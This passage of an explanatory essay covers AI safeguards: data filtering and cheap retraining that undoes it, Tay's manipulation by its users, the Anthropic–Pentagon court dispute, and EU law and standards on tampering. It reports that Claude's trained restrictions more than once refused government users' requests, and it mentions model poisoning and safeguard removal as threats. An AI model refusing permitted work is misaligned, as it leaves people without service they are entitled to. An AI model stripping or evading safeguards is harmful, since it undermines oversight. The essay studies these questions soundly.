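Filtering out a fact doesn't stop a model from using it if someone supplies it along with the question. Adding the rival safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood every attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried. They also taught the models false information about biological threats, but this didn't improve on filtering and often made the filtered models score higher on the test of dangerous knowledge.

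In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one 30th. Restoring the filtered model's medical ability took 13 times as much further training as restoring it in a model that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning", a process meant to remove that knowledge.

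Other researchers try to confine dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this by controlling which weights change when the model learns from biology texts. This method removed more biological knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of general knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses separate modules to learn virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. One training run can then provide five versions of the model, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. A hospital could receive a version with the virology module, and the public a version without it.

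Roland and colleagues found that leaving out a module was about as durable as filtering, but they tested this with only about half a million tokens of further training, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. They say they were modelling a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover some of the ability.

The safeguard's durability looks less impressive when measured in money than in training steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data and the necessary skills could undo the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100 in computing. They also filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict how proteins behave. This weakened the models' performance on viruses and largely preserved it elsewhere, but restoring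 the lost performance cost at most about $80.

The computation needed for recovery rises with model size, growing at least 30-fold between models with 150 million and 3 billion weights, a 20-fold increase in size. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle in much larger models. Rathi and Radford's results are less encouraging, because larger models in their experiments needed less further training in proportion to their original training. Neither study tested models with more than 3 billion weights, so the computation needed for today's largest open models is uncertain.

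The bigger difficulty for ethical rules is that these methods remove knowledge, not bad intentions. A developer can leave out most virology and still have a useful assistant, but cannot leave out the knowledge of people that good advice requires. Filtering can even make some values harder to teach. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models were worse at recognising toxic text when they had seen less of it. But their own filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, probably because they only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar. A model cannot recognise manipulation this way, because manipulative messages use the same words as honest ones.

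## Who may change the rules: law and disputes

A signature or a password can enforce a decision about who may change a machine's rules, but somebody has to make that decision first. Drechsler and Plump want only authenticated teachers to change a system's priorities, whereas Microsoft in effect gave everyone that power over its chatbot Tay. Tay would also repeat a sentence on request, and many of its worst posts were repetitions. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked. But the attackers needed no password, because talking to Tay was the authorised way to teach it.

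Chatbot developers generally keep a model's weights fixed between releases, so a user who manipulates one conversation does not change the model for everyone else. The company that trains the model therefore controls its lasting values. In 2026 the US government and one such company, Anthropic, went to court, partly over how much control a supplier should have.

### Two restrictions on a military model

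American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three ways the company limits what customers can do with Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, runs software that looks for harmful use, and makes customers accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security work, the monitoring software cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see its results.

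The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

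The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. According to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic said officials would have to call the company in real time to get permission for one. Michael said this would give Anthropic an "approval role" in military operations. A SLEEC rule, by contrast, lists its exceptions in advance.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was labeling the company a supply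 chain risk. He also banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this ban had no statutory basis.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon based the designation on two statutes with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
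| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

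In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the first statute targets covert acts, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation, but did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could attempt this, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new Claude model before using it.

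Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

The designation under the second statute remained in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, citing the active military conflict. The court upheld it two to one in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government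 users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions about regulation.

The California ruling gives a milder account of both kinds of incident. The refusals it describes, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

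The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about whether motive matters. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, for good or bad reasons. Under that reading, an openly declared safety restriction can count as manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

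The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because "any person" and "manipulate" cover more than "an adversary" and "subvert". On the constitutional question, though, the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events about why the government acted.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

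### A maker's influence after delivery

Much of the argument was about contract terms, but Katsas's reasoning also relied on values that Anthropic had trained into the model. A military user can break a contractual limit without Anthropic ever knowing, but trained values stay in the model after delivery, when Anthropic can no longer access it. They also remain if the parties remove a clause from the contract.

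This persistence helps prevent misuse because a customer cannot remove the value by editing a file, though a customer with the weights could try to train it away. But it also means that the customer depends on a machine whose values somebody else chose and nobody can fully read. Lawfare reports that the government was concerned that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's own morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. That concern is reasonable for an army, since a planning tool that refuses an order halfway through an operation could get people killed.

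It is a weaker reason for singling out Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so if the military changed suppliers, it would just rely on another company's training. The difference was a lack of trust in Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the appeals judges suggested at the May hearing that this lack of trust, together with AI's unpredictability, might be sufficient.

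Technical checks could settle only part of this. Attestation could show that the military is running the model it tested, but not how that model would behave in a situation nobody tried. Explicit rules would make the limits much clearer, because an officer could read the list of prohibitions in a system like Arkin's governor and know in advance what it would veto. But an army that can read and maintain such a list can usually delete entries too, so the maker would lose the lasting influence that trained values provide.

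### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230), which applies from January 20, 2027, covers tampering. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the regulation's health and safety requirements, and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any change to that software, whether legitimate or not. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. The machine must also log the safety software versions uploaded after the sale and keep each record for five years after the upload.

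These duties cover ethical rules only where they overlap with safety. A rule that stops a care robot's arm before it hits somebody is clearly safety software, but a rule against lying to the user probably is not. Swapping the priorities of privacy and truthfulness might therefore fall outside the regulation.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers a wider range of harms, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, for example by poisoning the training data. It would probably not have applied to Tay, because Tay's users were authorised to talk to it and a public chatbot would not normally count as high-risk.

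Under Article 25 of the Act, people can still change or repurpose an AI system after its release, but they may take on legal duties by doing so. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards takes on the legal duties of its provider. The same applies to anyone who changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot as a tool for ranking job applicants has to meet the requirements for high-risk AI. The original developer normally has to supply the company with information, unless it has clearly ruled out such a use.

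Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have resolved a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

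### Voluntary standards

Published standards cover ethics in more detail than these laws do, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

Under BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016, designers should look for ethical hazards as they already look for physical ones. Ethical hazards include deceiving users, invading their privacy and making them too dependent on a robot. Designers should then assess how serious each risk is and try to reduce it.

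IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by an international engineering association, sets out a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system, ranking those values, and turning them into requirements that engineers can trace back to their origin. It does not prescribe the values, so two companies could follow it and build robots that respond in opposite ways when a patient refuses her medicine.

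IEEE 7001, also from 2021, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. At the lower levels for users, a robot needs only good documentation or training material, while at higher levels it has to explain on request why it has just done something. The standard could help show that an honest robot's rules are intact, but a dishonest maker could ignore it. Winfield presents standards mainly as support for manufacturers who already want to behave well. He thinks companies are deterred more by the damage to their reputation if people find out.

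### Rules for autonomous weapons

Arkin designed his governor to apply the laws of war, but governments have never agreed on specific rules for weapons that choose their own targets. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of talks, they decided at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start drafting such rules. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to produce a text. Governments have not yet decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

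Whether a ban is binding will affect contracts like Anthropic's. If the United States accepted a binding ban, the banned uses would no longer fall under "all lawful uses", and a supplier would not need its own clause to exclude them. Under a nonbinding text those uses would remain lawful, and suppliers and their customers would again have to settle who may forbid them.

### Whether preventing misuse is beyond engineering

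Vanderelst and Winfield concluded from their shell game that engineers cannot prevent the misuse of robots and that legislation must. When they first wrote this in 2016, laws on weapons and product liability already applied to some robots, but the ethical codes experts had proposed for robotics were not binding.

The claim is most convincing about makers. Technical protections do little against a company that holds the signing key. But the company has an address, bank accounts and employees who can testify, so regulators can demand its documents, fine it and take its products off the market. They can do much the same to a hospital or care home that alters its robots.

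Law is much less effective against an anonymous hacker in another country, or somebody who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it at home. Even if the police find such a person, the harm may already have happened. Secure start-up and data filtering at least work in advance, without identifying the attacker.

Enforcing laws also requires technical evidence. Software that cheats on emissions tests was already illegal when Volkswagen installed it, but it went undetected for years, until researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. A maker that secretly changed a robot's ethics would be harder to catch, because there is no simple instrument for measuring manipulation. The software logs required by the Machinery Regulation should help investigators, provided the maker has not falsified them. So the problem seems to need engineering as well as law.

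Some engineering choices also need a public decision. In 2018 Winfield described a version of the server check in which a failure disables only the ethical rules, and the robot carries on without them. This avoids leaving a patient with a robot that has stopped working, but an attacker could remove the rules just by blocking the connection. Which failure is worse depends on the robot, so a regulator could specify for each type whether a failed check must disable the whole robot or only its ethical rules.

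### Whose values the rules contain

Whoever has the authority to write the rules can use them to impose their own values. Hegseth made this complaint about Anthropic when he said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". The argument has some force, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If the few companies with leading models all adopted the same restrictions, their terms of service would also work rather like laws that nobody had voted for.

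But Anthropic was refusing to sell something, not forbidding the government to obtain it elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said he had other suppliers. A company also knows things about how its model fails that a customer may not. If governments can punish any supplier that declines a use, "all lawful uses" may become the only terms on offer. Those terms aren't neutral either, because they leave each decision to the official using the system, within whatever limits legislators have set.

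It would also be almost useless as a formal specification. The formula G(use → lawful) is easy to write, but no program can reliably determine whether "lawful" is true. Even federal judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully towards Anthropic.

The designers, users and regulators whom Charisi and colleagues want to convince could divide the authority to change the rules. Legislators could set the outer limits, and makers could add stricter ones as long as they published them, which would address the worry about hidden guardrails. Customers could then adjust anything those limits left open, or buy from another maker. This would still leave out people who are neither makers nor customers. For example, the Americans whom Claude might have helped to monitor were not a party to the contract, and their protection depended on whether Anthropic and the Pentagon chose to include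 it.
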